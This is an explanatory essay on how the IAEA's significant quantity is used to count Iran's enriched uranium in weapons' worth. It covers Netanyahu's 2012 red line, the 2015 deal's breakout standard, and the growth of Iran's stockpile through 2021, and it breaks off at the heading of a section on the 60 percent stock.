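# Counting Iran's enriched uranium in weapons' worth, and what a similar unit for AI compute might do

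## What a significant quantity is and how it becomes a number of bombs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its quarterly reports on Iran list the country's enriched uranium in kilograms. Few people outside the field can judge what 400 kg of enriched uranium amounts to, so officials, analysts and journalists convert the kilograms into bombs. Most divide by the significant quantity (SQ), a unit the IAEA uses to plan inspections. They call each portion a weapon's worth, meaning enough material for one bomb under their assumptions.

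Converting uranium into a number of bombs has been part of the public debate about Iran since at least 2012, when Israel's prime minister drew a red line at the United Nations based on the amount of enriched uranium needed for a first bomb. The conversion was used again in the negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal, and after Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and IAEA inspectors could no longer monitor the stockpile. Governments also argue over how much AI compute (the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models) a rival state should be able to acquire, but they have no single agreed public unit for the amount it already has.

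### Enrichment and the unit

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself, as the physicist John Holdren explained in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Iran has done this with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride, a gas of uranium and fluorine, to separate it into one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and some advanced designs work best at close to 20 percent. Weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent, and uranium at about that level is called weapon-grade.

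The weight of a stock of uranium means little without its enrichment level, the percentage that is uranium-235. A hundred kilograms of uranium contains 5 kg of uranium-235 at 5 percent enrichment and 60 kg at 60 percent. The SQ is therefore based on the weight of the uranium-235 alone.

The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines an SQ as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains 20 percent or more uranium-235, one SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, one SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235. The second value applies to both low-enriched uranium (LEU) and natural uranium, and the IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one SQ. Both values are weights of the uranium-235 alone, so the uranium containing it always weighs more.

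The 1972 model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the objective of "the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *IAEA Safeguards*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. The agreement left the key terms undefined. An advisory group of safeguards experts worked on defining them for several years and submitted figures in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research organization. Besides the significant quantity (SQ), the group put numbers on how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, how probable detection should be, and how high a chance of a false alarm they could accept.

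The SQ still determines how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect. A state might remove an SQ all at once or in small amounts over many months, and inspectors plan for both. The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility requires them to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period, and that nobody has abruptly removed one during the calendar year. The goal does not require them to convert a country's whole stock into a number of bombs.

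### Common misreadings

In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the nonproliferation specialist George Moore (2025) rejects the two usual explanations of the SQ, that it is the approximate amount of material needed for a bomb and that it is the minimum amount. The magazine article that prompted his note gave the first explanation, describing an SQ as about enough for one Nagasaki-like weapon.

The IAEA's wording supports Moore on the second point. An SQ is the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, which does not mean that a smaller amount is harmless. The IAEA also warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction in given conditions. An SQ includes an allowance for material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting and shaping it, so some of the 25 kg would never reach the finished device. The IAEA applies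 the same 25 kg to every state, whatever its engineers can do, so the figure cannot describe any particular design.

Moore's more practical argument is about money. Inspectors have to come often enough that a state cannot divert an SQ between visits, so a smaller SQ means more visits. Moore estimates that if the IAEA cut its SQ for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent. The IAEA is chronically short of funds, which makes any change to the values a political matter among its member states. It could keep its current value for budgetary reasons even if weapons experts came to think it too high or too low. The US Department of Energy already uses 4 kg for plutonium, because it chose its number for a different purpose and made different assumptions about the adversary.

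Moore is less persuasive against the looser popular habit of treating one SQ as about one bomb's material. The definition refers to "a nuclear explosive device", in the singular, and when IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state might obtain material for a weapon, they treat one SQ in metal form as the end of the route. But the definition marks the amount at which a first device can no longer be ruled out. It doesn't justify reading ten SQs as a forecast of ten weapons, especially since specialists disagree about how much uranium one weapon takes.

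### Where the 42 kilograms come from

The best-known figure in the whole discussion follows from one division. An SQ of HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235, and in uranium enriched to 60 percent, six-tenths of the weight is uranium-235:

25 kg ÷ 0.60 = 41.7 kg of uranium, or about 42 kg.

At 90 percent the same calculation gives 27.8 kg. In *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, the physicist Edwin Lyman (2025) points out that an SQ at 60 percent weighs one and a half times as much as one at 90 percent.

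Press reports usually attach a condition to the number. An Associated Press report of 31 May 2025, carried by Fortune (2025), described about 42 kg of 60 percent uranium as theoretically enough for one atomic bomb "if enriched further to 90%". That description combines separate calculations for the material before and after further enrichment. The 42 kg initially contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Further enrichment splits the material into a richer part and a poorer part, and because the poorer part still contains some uranium-235, the richer part contains less than 25 kg of it.

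The amount of uranium-235 left in the poorer part depends on how thoroughly the operator strips it. *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) estimates that 41.7 kg of 60 percent uranium would yield about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. At 90 percent, those 25 kg contain 22.5 kg of uranium-235, or 0.9 SQ. The other 2.5 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the original amount, stays in the poorer part. At that rate, a full SQ of weapon-grade uranium would take about 46 kg of the 60 percent material. Holdren uses 1.55 kg of 60 percent uranium for each kilogram at 93 percent, which leaves almost no uranium-235 behind. Dividing a stock by 42 and adding "if enriched further" therefore overstates the count by between almost nothing and about a tenth. The difference hardly matters for a single bomb, but over several hundred kilograms it can amount to a whole weapon's worth.

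The added condition also misleads because readers of the press version could easily think that Iran must enrich its uranium further before it has material for a bomb. The IAEA classes all HEU as direct-use material, which means that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without more enrichment. Lyman calls the widespread belief that Iran needs 90 percent uranium "simply wrong", and Albright and Burkhard, who think Iran would probably prefer the higher level, call it a common fallacy. By the IAEA's definition, 42 kg of 60 percent uranium is already one SQ.

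### The step at 20 percent

The count jumps at 20 percent enrichment because the SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235 at or above that level and 75 kg below it. For example, 100 kg of uranium enriched to exactly 20 percent holds 20 kg of uranium-235, and 20 divided by 25 is 0.8 SQ. At just under 20 percent, 100 kg holds practically the same 20 kg of uranium-235, but 20 divided by 75 is 0.27 SQ. The table applies the same arithmetic to the enrichment levels that come up most often.

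| Enrichment | Uranium-235 in one SQ | Uranium that makes up one SQ | SQs in 100 kg of uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 75 kg | 1,500 kg | 0.07 |
| Just under 20 percent | 75 kg | about 375 kg | 0.27 |
| 20 percent | 25 kg | 125 kg | 0.8 |
| 60 percent | 25 kg | 41.7 kg | 2.4 |
| 90 percent | 25 kg | 27.8 kg | 3.6 |

The IAEA uses two values because it classes LEU as indirect-use material, which a state has to process further before it can make an explosive from it. The IAEA therefore tolerates a larger amount before it counts an SQ. The choice of 20 percent also has some basis in physics. Holdren describes it as the concentration at which a uranium explosive becomes theoretically possible, though hardly practical, since the mass required would be so large. But uranium at 19.9 percent is nearly the same as uranium at 20.1 percent, and the threefold difference between their SQ values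 comes from the accounting rules. The line is also disputed. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), traces a planned US review of fuels enriched to between 10 and 20 percent to a 2024 article in *Science* on their weapons potential.

The step matters in Iran's case because part of the country's stock is reported as enriched up to the level where the step occurs. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report from November of that year, lists 184.1 kg of uranium enriched "up to 20%" as of 13 June 2025. The same report classes uranium at "20% U-235 and higher" as HEU, so the upper limit of the label is also the boundary between LEU and HEU. If all of this uranium were enriched to 20%, it would contain about 36.8 kg of uranium-235. That is about 1.5 SQ if counted as HEU,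 but only about half an SQ if counted as LEU from just below the boundary. An analyst's choice of category can therefore change Iran's total by about one weapon's worth.

The IAEA also keeps accounts in a unit without such a step, the "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 20 percent comes to 4 effective kilograms (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and at 19.9 percent to 3.96. The same weight at 60 percent comes to 36, nine times the figure for 20 percent, while the SQ count only triples. Effective kilograms don't correspond to anything the public could picture, which may be why only specialists use them.

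### Two ways to weigh the same uranium

Iran keeps most of its enriched uranium as hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine, so a stock can be measured by the mass of the whole compound or of the uranium alone. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could hold up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) gives the official equivalent as 202.8 kg of uranium. Uranium therefore makes up about 67.6 percent of the compound's mass, and multiplying a hexafluoride mass by 0.676 gives the uranium mass.

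The 42 kg figure is uranium mass. One SQ at 60 percent weighs 41.7 kg as uranium but about 61.6 kg as uranium hexafluoride, so dividing a hexafluoride weight by 42 overstates the number of weapons by about half. Careful analysts give both weights. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington group that analyzes each IAEA report on Iran, gave the country's 60 percent stock in August 2024 as 164.7 kg in uranium mass or 243.6 kg in "hex mass".

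The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 31 May 2025, gives production in hexafluoride mass and then, a few paragraphs later, stocks in uranium mass. It reports that the Fordow enrichment plant produced 166.6 kg of hexafluoride enriched to 60 percent between 8 February and 16 May. That contains about 112.6 kg of uranium, or 2.7 weapons' worth at 42 kg each. Dividing the hexafluoride mass by 42 without converting it first would give almost four.

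Specialists make mistakes too. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing paper for members of the US Congress updated in October, attributes to the IAEA an estimate of 440.9 "kg of UF6" (uranium hexafluoride) enriched up to 60 percent. The IAEA's figure is 440.9 kg of uranium in the form of hexafluoride. Taken literally, the briefing's wording would leave Iran with about 298 kg of uranium at that level, an undercount of more than three weapons' worth.

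### Material, time and a finished weapon

A count in SQs describes a quantity of material. It usually appears alongside two terms that concern time. The first, breakout time, is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Like the SQ count, it depends on the size and enrichment of the stock, but it also depends on how much enrichment capacity the state can use, so two states with identical stocks can have very different breakout times. If a state loses its centrifuges but keeps its uranium, its SQ count stays the same while its breakout time lengthens.

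Breakout time ends when the weapon-grade uranium exists. Weaponization is the work of turning that material into a usable bomb, from making the metal parts to building the rest of the device. In March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service. In April another department estimate put the weaponization steps at about one year. A state can work on both at once, as US intelligence analysts assumed when they made their estimates for the 2015 deal. On that assumption, the slower job determines the date of the first bomb, and in 2022 that was weaponization. The one-year estimate was uncertain, though. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce an actual weapon, but did not explain the assumptions behind the figure.

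The IAEA publishes much shorter "conversion times," which estimate how long a state would take to turn a given material into the finished metal components of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for HEU metal and one to three weeks for HEU as an oxide or another pure compound, including hexafluoride. It is three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent enrichment, which must be enriched further first.

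For these figures, the IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs for conversion and manufacturing, has tested its processes, perhaps with dummy parts, and has manufactured, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear components of the weapon. The figures exclude the time needed to carry the material to the plant and to assemble the device at the end. This pessimism is sensible for planning inspections, because inspectors cannot see into a state's workshops, and a detection schedule that relied on the state being unprepared would be too slow if the state had prepared. The IAEA uses such estimates to set its deadlines for detecting a missing SQ. The deadline for HEU in Iran is one month.

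The same figures would be a poor forecast for Iran. The Congressional Research Service notes that IAEA reports have indicated that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system. The conversion times apply only when both, among other things, are finished. An article that pairs "42 kg, enough for one bomb" with "one to three weeks" takes both numbers from the inspectors' worst case and leaves out most of the year that American officials in 2022 allowed for weaponization.

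## One weapon's worth as a limit: the 2012 red line and the 2015 nuclear deal

Public claims that Iran had enough uranium for one bomb date from around 2009, and they concerned low-enriched uranium. *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013), from the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, says Iran reached that point in 2009, when its stock passed 1,500 kg, which the institute treats as the minimum for a single weapon. The IAEA reported Iran's stocks at the time as the mass of uranium hexafluoride. If the 1,500 kg is measured that way, it contains about 1,014 kg of uranium and, at 3.5 percent enrichment, about 35 kg of uranium-235. That was less than half an SQ by the IAEA's own unit for LEU. People who called it one bomb's worth assumed that Iran would enrich the whole stock to weapon-grade, lose some of the uranium-235 in the depleted part, and finish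 with about 25 kg. In 2012, Israel's prime minister used the same kind of calculation to set a limit, with an implied threat of attack if Iran crossed it.

### The speech and the drawing

On 27 September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb with a lit fuse and drew a red line across it. In the speech (*Full Text of Netanyahu's U.N. Address*, Washington Examiner, 2012), he described three stages on the way to a first bomb: accumulating enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched, then enough highly enriched. He said Iran had finished the first stage and, at its current rate, would finish the second by the following spring or summer. After that, he said, it would need only a few months, or possibly a few weeks, to have the material for a bomb. He wanted the limit set before Iran completed the second stage.

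Netanyahu set the limit on uranium because outsiders could see Iran enriching it. Enriching enough for a weapon takes years and thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which other countries can find and attack. He argued that Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, perhaps within months, and that nobody could count on finding the workshop. Western and Israeli intelligence had already missed an enrichment plant under a mountain for more than two years. Netanyahu also told the delegates that his figures came from public IAEA reports. Many people used those reports to check Iran's progress toward the limit every three months.

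The drawing had marks at 70 and 90 percent, which puzzled much of its audience. *Bibi's Bomb* (2012), an anonymous guest post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, explains them as shares of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon-grade. It starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves seven in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves seven in 35, or 20 percent. After that, removing only 27 more leaves seven in eight, which is close to weapon-grade. The usual measure of enrichment effort, which also allows for the uranium-235 that goes to waste, puts 5 percent uranium about 70 percent of the way to weapon-grade and 20 percent uranium about 90 percent.

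These percentages describe how far uranium has been enriched, regardless of the amount. Even a single gram at 20 percent is nine-tenths of the way. To turn the drawing into a limit that Iran could cross on a particular day, someone had to specify an amount of uranium.

### What 240 kilograms amounted to

An Israeli official soon put the red line at 240 kg of 20 percent uranium, enough for one warhead after further enrichment, according to The Guardian's *Iran steps up pace and capacity of uranium enrichment, says IAEA report*. Others gave different amounts. The Jerusalem Center used 225 kg, *Iran Update 163* from BASIC, a British-American security think tank, used 250 kg, and an Israeli columnist quoted by Arms Control Wonk used 260 kg. *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications*, written by Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann (2012) for the Arms Control Association in Washington,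 gave a range of roughly 220 to 250 kg.

Reports of the 240 kg figure did not say whether it meant uranium or uranium hexafluoride. They also gave no SQ value, which depends on whether the material counts as HEU or LEU. The largest of the four possible readings is more than four times the smallest.

| 240 kg taken as | Uranium | Uranium-235 at 20 percent | SQs if counted as HEU | SQs if counted as LEU |
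|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mass | 240 kg | 48 kg | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Hexafluoride mass | 162 kg | 32 kg | 1.3 | 0.43 |

The 240 kg is almost certainly a mass of uranium hexafluoride. The Guardian compared it directly with the IAEA's figures for 20 percent material, which were hexafluoride weights. Hexafluoride also fits the expected yield better. The Israeli columnist expected 260 kg of 20 percent material to yield 26 to 28 kg of uranium at 93 percent, which contains about 25 kg of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, 240 kg of hexafluoride contains 32 kg of uranium-235, so Iran could lose about 7 kg in the process and still have that amount. The same mass of uranium would contain 48 kg, and Iran would have to lose nearly half of it to end up with only one weapon's worth.

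The choice between the HEU and LEU values is less obvious, because the SQ changes at exactly 20 percent. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Where Is Israel's Red Line for Iran?* (2012), IAEA inspectors measured material from the Fordow plant in April 2012 and found it enriched to 19.2 percent, which makes it LEU. At that enrichment, 240 kg of hexafluoride comes to about 0.42 SQ. Israel's limit for "one bomb" was therefore less than half an SQ under the IAEA's accounting rules. The two figures are compatible, since Israeli officials were counting the weapon-grade uranium that Iran could later make from the stock. But a reader who knew that one SQ meant about one bomb and looked up the value for Iran's material would have concluded that the red line was far too low.

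Some critics thought the limit was too high. *Where Is Israel's Red Line for Iran?*, written anonymously shortly before the speech, started from the 91.4 kg of 20 percent hexafluoride in the IAEA's August report. This contained 61.8 kg of uranium, of which 11.9 kg was uranium-235. Material that Iran had already sent to be made into reactor fuel, but could still recover, contained about the same amount again. After allowances for losses, the total was about 20 kg. The paper argued that the IAEA's 25 kg was much too large for a realistic weapon, and concluded that Iran probably had a bomb's worth already.

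The Harvard professor Graham Allison criticized the limit from the other side in Haaretz's *Did Bibi's bomb bomb?* (October 2012). He agreed that uranium at 20 percent was nine-tenths of the way to weapon-grade, and that Iran could have a first bomb's worth of it within about six months. But he doubted that any government would use it to build a bomb. To enrich it further at its declared plants, Iran would have to expel the inspectors, which would give Israel and the United States a good justification for an attack and several months to respond. At best, Iran would end up with one untested bomb. A state that wanted a deterrent would wait until it had material for about six bombs, so that it could test one and keep the rest. Allison estimated that Iran was at least two years from having that much.

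*Bibi's Bomb* suggests that having a fixed limit mattered more to Netanyahu than the exact number. Iran had moved from 5 percent to 20 percent enrichment in steps too small to provoke a war, and might reach 90 percent the same way. Any distinct, recognizable limit would stop that. The post still calls the policy dangerous, because bombing could not end the program and might push Iran to build a weapon sooner.

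### How Iran stayed below the line

Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in February 2010. It said it needed the material to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes. A plant at Esfahan converted the enriched uranium hexafluoride gas into a solid oxide and pressed it into fuel plates. Centrifuges work only with gas, so each kilogram converted reduced the stock that Iran could quickly enrich further.

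The table gives the IAEA's totals in hexafluoride mass. The 2012 figures are from the two Arms Control Wonk and Arms Control Association articles, and the February 2013 figures are from the Jerusalem Center. Later figures come directly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), issued that May, and from the August and November reports that followed. The amount removed is the change in the difference between the first two columns.

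| IAEA report | Produced since 2010 | Left as hexafluoride | Removed since the previous report | Uranium-235 in what was left, at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg | – | 12 kg |
| November 2012 | 232 kg | 135 kg | about 0 | 18 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg | 16 kg | 23 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg | 29 kg | 25 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg | 45 kg | 25 kg |
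| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg | 28 kg | 26 kg |

Iran's total production passed 240 kg in the winter of 2012–13, but its stock of hexafluoride never did. In November 2012 The Guardian projected that the stock would reach 240 kg by the middle of June 2013 if Iran kept up its pace and converted no more of it. Without further conversion, the stock would indeed have passed that level, reaching about 275 kg by August 2013. But Iran converted more, and the stock that August was 186 kg.

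The Jerusalem Center concluded that Iran had been "careful not to cross" the line, and several facts support this. Iran removed more material as the stock approached 240 kg, and between May and August 2013 it converted almost as much as it produced. It also had little need for so much reactor fuel. The head of its atomic energy organization said in August 2011 that Iran had already produced more 20 percent uranium than the reactor required, and Allison estimated that Iran had enough for at least six years.

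The timing makes the conclusion less certain. Iran started converting the material in December 2011, nine months before the speech, and it set aside nothing more for conversion in the quarter when Netanyahu spoke. Iran had also always said it would make the uranium into fuel. The figures are consistent with a government watching the limit, but also with a fuel plant gradually working faster.

People also disagreed about which uranium to count. Common Dreams (2012), a US news site, objected that the IAEA's November 2012 figure for material "in storage" included some that Iran had already sent to Esfahan but not yet converted. The IAEA's 2013 reports confirm that the agency counted this way, since their figure for the remaining hexafluoride includes cylinders attached to the conversion process. By this argument, the published stock was somewhat larger than the amount Iran was holding in reserve.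 By August 2013 Iran had fed 185 kg of hexafluoride, containing 125 kg of uranium, into the conversion process. About 87 kg of uranium had come out as oxide, about 11 kg was in scrap, and the rest was still in the equipment or in waste. Iran could still have turned the oxide back into gas. Davenport and colleagues estimated that doing this with finished fuel plates would take several months, and thought inspectors were unlikely to miss it.

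In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, told a conference that Iran had crossed Netanyahu's line. Netanyahu replied within days that Iran was approaching the line but had "yet to cross" it, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*. IAEA figures could support either claim, because Iran had produced well over 240 kg but had well under 240 kg left as gas. By August a third reading was possible. The remaining gas was still 54 kg short of the Israeli limit, but if all of it was at 20 percent, it contained about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one SQ when counted as HEU.

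The line also covered only one part of Iran's program. Between November 2012 and November 2013, Iran's stock of hexafluoride enriched up to 5 percent grew from about 5,300 kg to about 7,150 kg. In the last nine months of that period, the number of first-generation centrifuges installed at its main plant, Natanz, rose from about 12,700 to 15,420. Iran also installed 1,008 of a newer, faster model there, though it had not started enriching with them. None of this counted toward the 240 kg, but all of it could have shortened the time Iran needed to make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium. The stock enriched up to 5 percent was also hard to express in bombs. The Jerusalem Center thought that 5,974 kg would suffice for at least three or four bombs, but in an earlier piece it had estimated that 5,688 kg would suffice for five or six.

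Diplomacy resolved the issue of the 20 percent stock. In November 2013, Iran and six governments agreed on an interim deal, which took effect in January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, and the IAEA (2014) reported that it was diluting part of the remaining 160.6 kg of hexafluoride and converting the rest. The IAEA later confirmed that Iran had finished diluting and converting the material.

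### A weapon's worth or a nuclear test

President Obama's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu and many American politicians wanted to stop Iran from gaining the capability to make one, which in practice they usually took to mean one SQ of highly enriched uranium. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) argues that each position rests on an assumption about whether Iran would test a weapon. Treating one SQ as equivalent to a bomb makes sense if Iran would build weapons without testing them, because outsiders might never find out. If Iran would test first, it makes sense to wait for a weapon, because a test is almost impossible to hide. Hymans and Gratias argue that Iran would test, and that a test is therefore the better sign that a state has become a nuclear power.

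Of the ten states generally thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, Hymans and Gratias count only Israel as having fielded them without a test. Some scholars add South Africa and Pakistan, but Hymans and Gratias cite circumstantial evidence of a secret South African test in 1979. They also cite a former Pakistani president, who said that the country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. Japan has produced thousands of SQs of nuclear material by reprocessing reactor fuel but has built no weapons, so political obstacles can stop a state that has the material. Technical obstacles can also stop one. In the early 1990s, American officials credited North Korea with one or two weapons because of the plutonium they thought it had, but the first device it tested, in 2006, performed poorly.

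Hymans and Gratias also think a nuclear test is easier to judge than a stockpile. A test gives other states hard evidence, whereas estimates of how much material a secretive government has are often guesswork, as the errors about Iraq before the 2003 war showed. If Washington treats having enough material for a bomb as having a bomb, a state without a working weapon may be able to bluff. And a government that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence has a reason to prove that they work.

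Hymans and Gratias answer the objection that Iran might copy Israel by pointing to the unusual conditions under which Israel kept its weapons secret and untested. Israel's institutions could keep a secret, its main ally agreed not to expose it, no other state in its region had nuclear weapons, and its scientists were very capable and had French help. Iran had quarreling factions, a hostile United States, nuclear-armed rivals nearby and a record of technical trouble.

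Because Iran had never had a nuclear weapon to test, Hymans and Gratias looked at its missiles. They compiled every publicly reported flight of its medium-range ballistic missiles and space rockets from 1998 to late 2012 and found 35, more than two-thirds of them since the start of 2006. They attribute 16 to technical or operational reasons, 12 to sending a message abroad and seven to domestic politics. At least six failed. Iran kept testing after the UN Security Council banned such launches in 2010, often just before nuclear negotiations, and it usually announced the tests that succeeded. Israel, by contrast, appears to have deployed missiles for almost twenty years before it launched one from its own territory.

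The missile record is good evidence that Iran's leaders did not trust untried technology and did not mind being seen testing it. It is weaker evidence about a nuclear test, because a missile test uses up one missile of many, while a state with a single weapon's worth of uranium would have to use all of it. This fits Allison's expectation that Iran would wait for several bombs' worth, and it means that a long time could pass between the first SQ and a test.

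The best reply to Hymans and Gratias, which they set out fairly themselves, rests on that interval. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but once a state takes a weapon's worth out of their sight, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has built a bomb. Material may therefore be the last stage that outsiders can reliably follow. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary who had doubts about going to war with Iran, asked about a state that stops just short of a weapon: "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Netanyahu made the same point with his argument about the classroom-sized workshop. On this view, a test is a reliable sign but comes too late for an attack to prevent the first weapon.

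Hymans and Gratias answer that American intelligence would probably see the preparations for a test, and that outsiders discovered even Israel's arsenal. But their evidence mostly concerns when a state should count as having nuclear weapons, while Netanyahu had asked when it could still be stopped. They accept that reaching one SQ would be a major event, and say that their article does not settle what to do about Iran. Netanyahu's argument also has a weakness, because it relies on good information about the material. In about 1999, as Hymans and Gratias recount, the CIA told President Clinton that it could no longer rule out an Iranian weapon. The agency had no new intelligence and had only reconsidered the fact that it could not prove Iran had not bought an SQ of material from the former Soviet Union.

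### From an amount to a year

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also used one weapon's worth as its measure, but its main standard was the time Iran would need to produce that much, known as breakout time. Iran concluded the deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. While Iran complied fully, its breakout time was 12 months, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline*. In 2013, the Jerusalem Center wrote that, by most estimates, Iran would need two to four months to turn a sufficient stock of 20 percent enriched uranium into weapon-grade uranium.

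Three limits together produced the year. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, and enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1.

The cap on the stock meant that Iran would start with too little enriched uranium for a bomb. At 3.67 percent, 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is a tenth of an SQ of LEU, or about 30 percent of the 25 kg in an SQ of HEU. Even with no losses, Iran would have to get more than two-thirds of the uranium-235 for an SQ of HEU by enriching natural uranium, which takes much longer than starting from LEU.

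The cap would have achieved little without the enrichment limit. If Iran had held the same 300 kg at 20 percent enrichment, it would have had about 40 kg of uranium-235, more than it needed for one weapon, and would already have done nine-tenths of the enrichment work.

The centrifuge limit controlled how fast Iran could do the remaining work. A cap on the number of machines alone would have done little to limit that speed, because advanced centrifuges enrich much faster than the IR-1, so the deal allowed them only in small numbers and for research. One that Iran began testing in 2021 can, by USIP's account, enrich 50 times faster than the IR-1. The deal also banned enrichment at Fordow, the plant under the mountain, until 2031. In November 2013 Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow together, though many were not running.

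Relaxing any one of these limits would have shortened the year. A larger stock would have left less natural uranium to process, a higher enrichment level would have left less work per kilogram, and more or better centrifuges would have done the work sooner. A standard based on breakout time therefore had an advantage over the 240 kg line, which covered only one kind of uranium. In 2013 Iran could stay below that line while it added centrifuges and low-enriched uranium, both of which would have shortened its breakout time.

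The main argument for the standard was that it gave other governments time to react. Allison had made the same argument in 2012 for a warning period of several months. A year gave governments more time to confirm what was happening, try diplomacy and sanctions, and prepare to use force if those failed. That time was useful only if inspectors noticed a violation early, so the deal also expanded their access. In May 2018 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said Iran was under "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime".

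### What the year left out

The 12 months did not include weaponization. The Jerusalem Center had warned in 2013 that an agreement limited to one aspect of Iran's program would let others advance, including work on warheads, missiles and better centrifuges. The danger was that Iran might do the weapons work secretly beforehand. The first bomb could then follow soon after the uranium was ready, leaving only about a year's warning. Even then, the one-year estimate would not be too long, since no bomb could be ready before its uranium.

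The deal addressed that danger outside the breakout calculation. Under a separate plan with the IAEA, Iran answered questions about its suspected past weapons work. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes how Amano delivered a final assessment in December 2015 and the IAEA's board then closed the matter. The deal also prohibited certain activities related to weaponization, but outsiders had little way to judge how well inspectors could verify that ban. USIP notes that the IAEA's June 2017 report, which found Iran in compliance, gave no details of how the agency was checking for those activities.

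Secret sites were a more serious problem for the calculation, because a breakout estimate includes only the plants that the people making it know about. An exile group had revealed undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran in 2002, and the secret plant at Fordow had become public in 2009. If Iran had another hidden plant and uranium to feed it, the 12-month estimate would be unreliable. Defenders of the deal relied on inspections to address this problem. In 2013 the IAEA had said that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material unless Iran applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Iran began applying it under the deal.

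Later events gave each side some support. In November 2019 the IAEA reported uranium traces at a location that Iran had not declared, and in 2020 Iran refused inspectors access to two sites for months. The suspected activities dated from the early 2000s. These events showed that Iran had probably concealed nuclear work and was still reluctant to explain it, but they were not evidence of a hidden enrichment plant. The standard was also temporary, because the limit of 5,060 centrifuges applied only until 2025.

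The deal began to fail before that date for other reasons. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service, official reports indicated that Iran was still complying until July 2019, when the IAEA verified that it had begun to exceed the limits. By the end of that year, Iran held more than 300 kg of hexafluoride, was enriching to 4.5 percent, was using advanced centrifuges to accumulate enriched uranium, and had resumed enrichment at Fordow.

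In September 2020 the stock had reached 2,105 kg. USIP correctly describes this as about ten times the limit, because the 2,105 kg counts only uranium and the 300 kg cap contained 202.8 kg of uranium. Breakout time had fallen from 12 months to three or four, but it had been the same in June, when the stock was about 1,570 kg. Iran had added a third to its uranium in three months without coming any closer to a first bomb by this measure. In June it already had more than the roughly 1,000 kg of uranium that people in 2009 had considered enough for one bomb, so the additional material mainly increased the number of bombs that could follow.

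Iran shortened its breakout time more when it abandoned the enrichment limit altogether. In January 2021 it resumed enrichment to 20 percent, and in April it told the IAEA that it would go to 60 percent. Less than a year later, a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week.

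## The 60 percent stock from one weapon's worth to ten, 2021 to 2025

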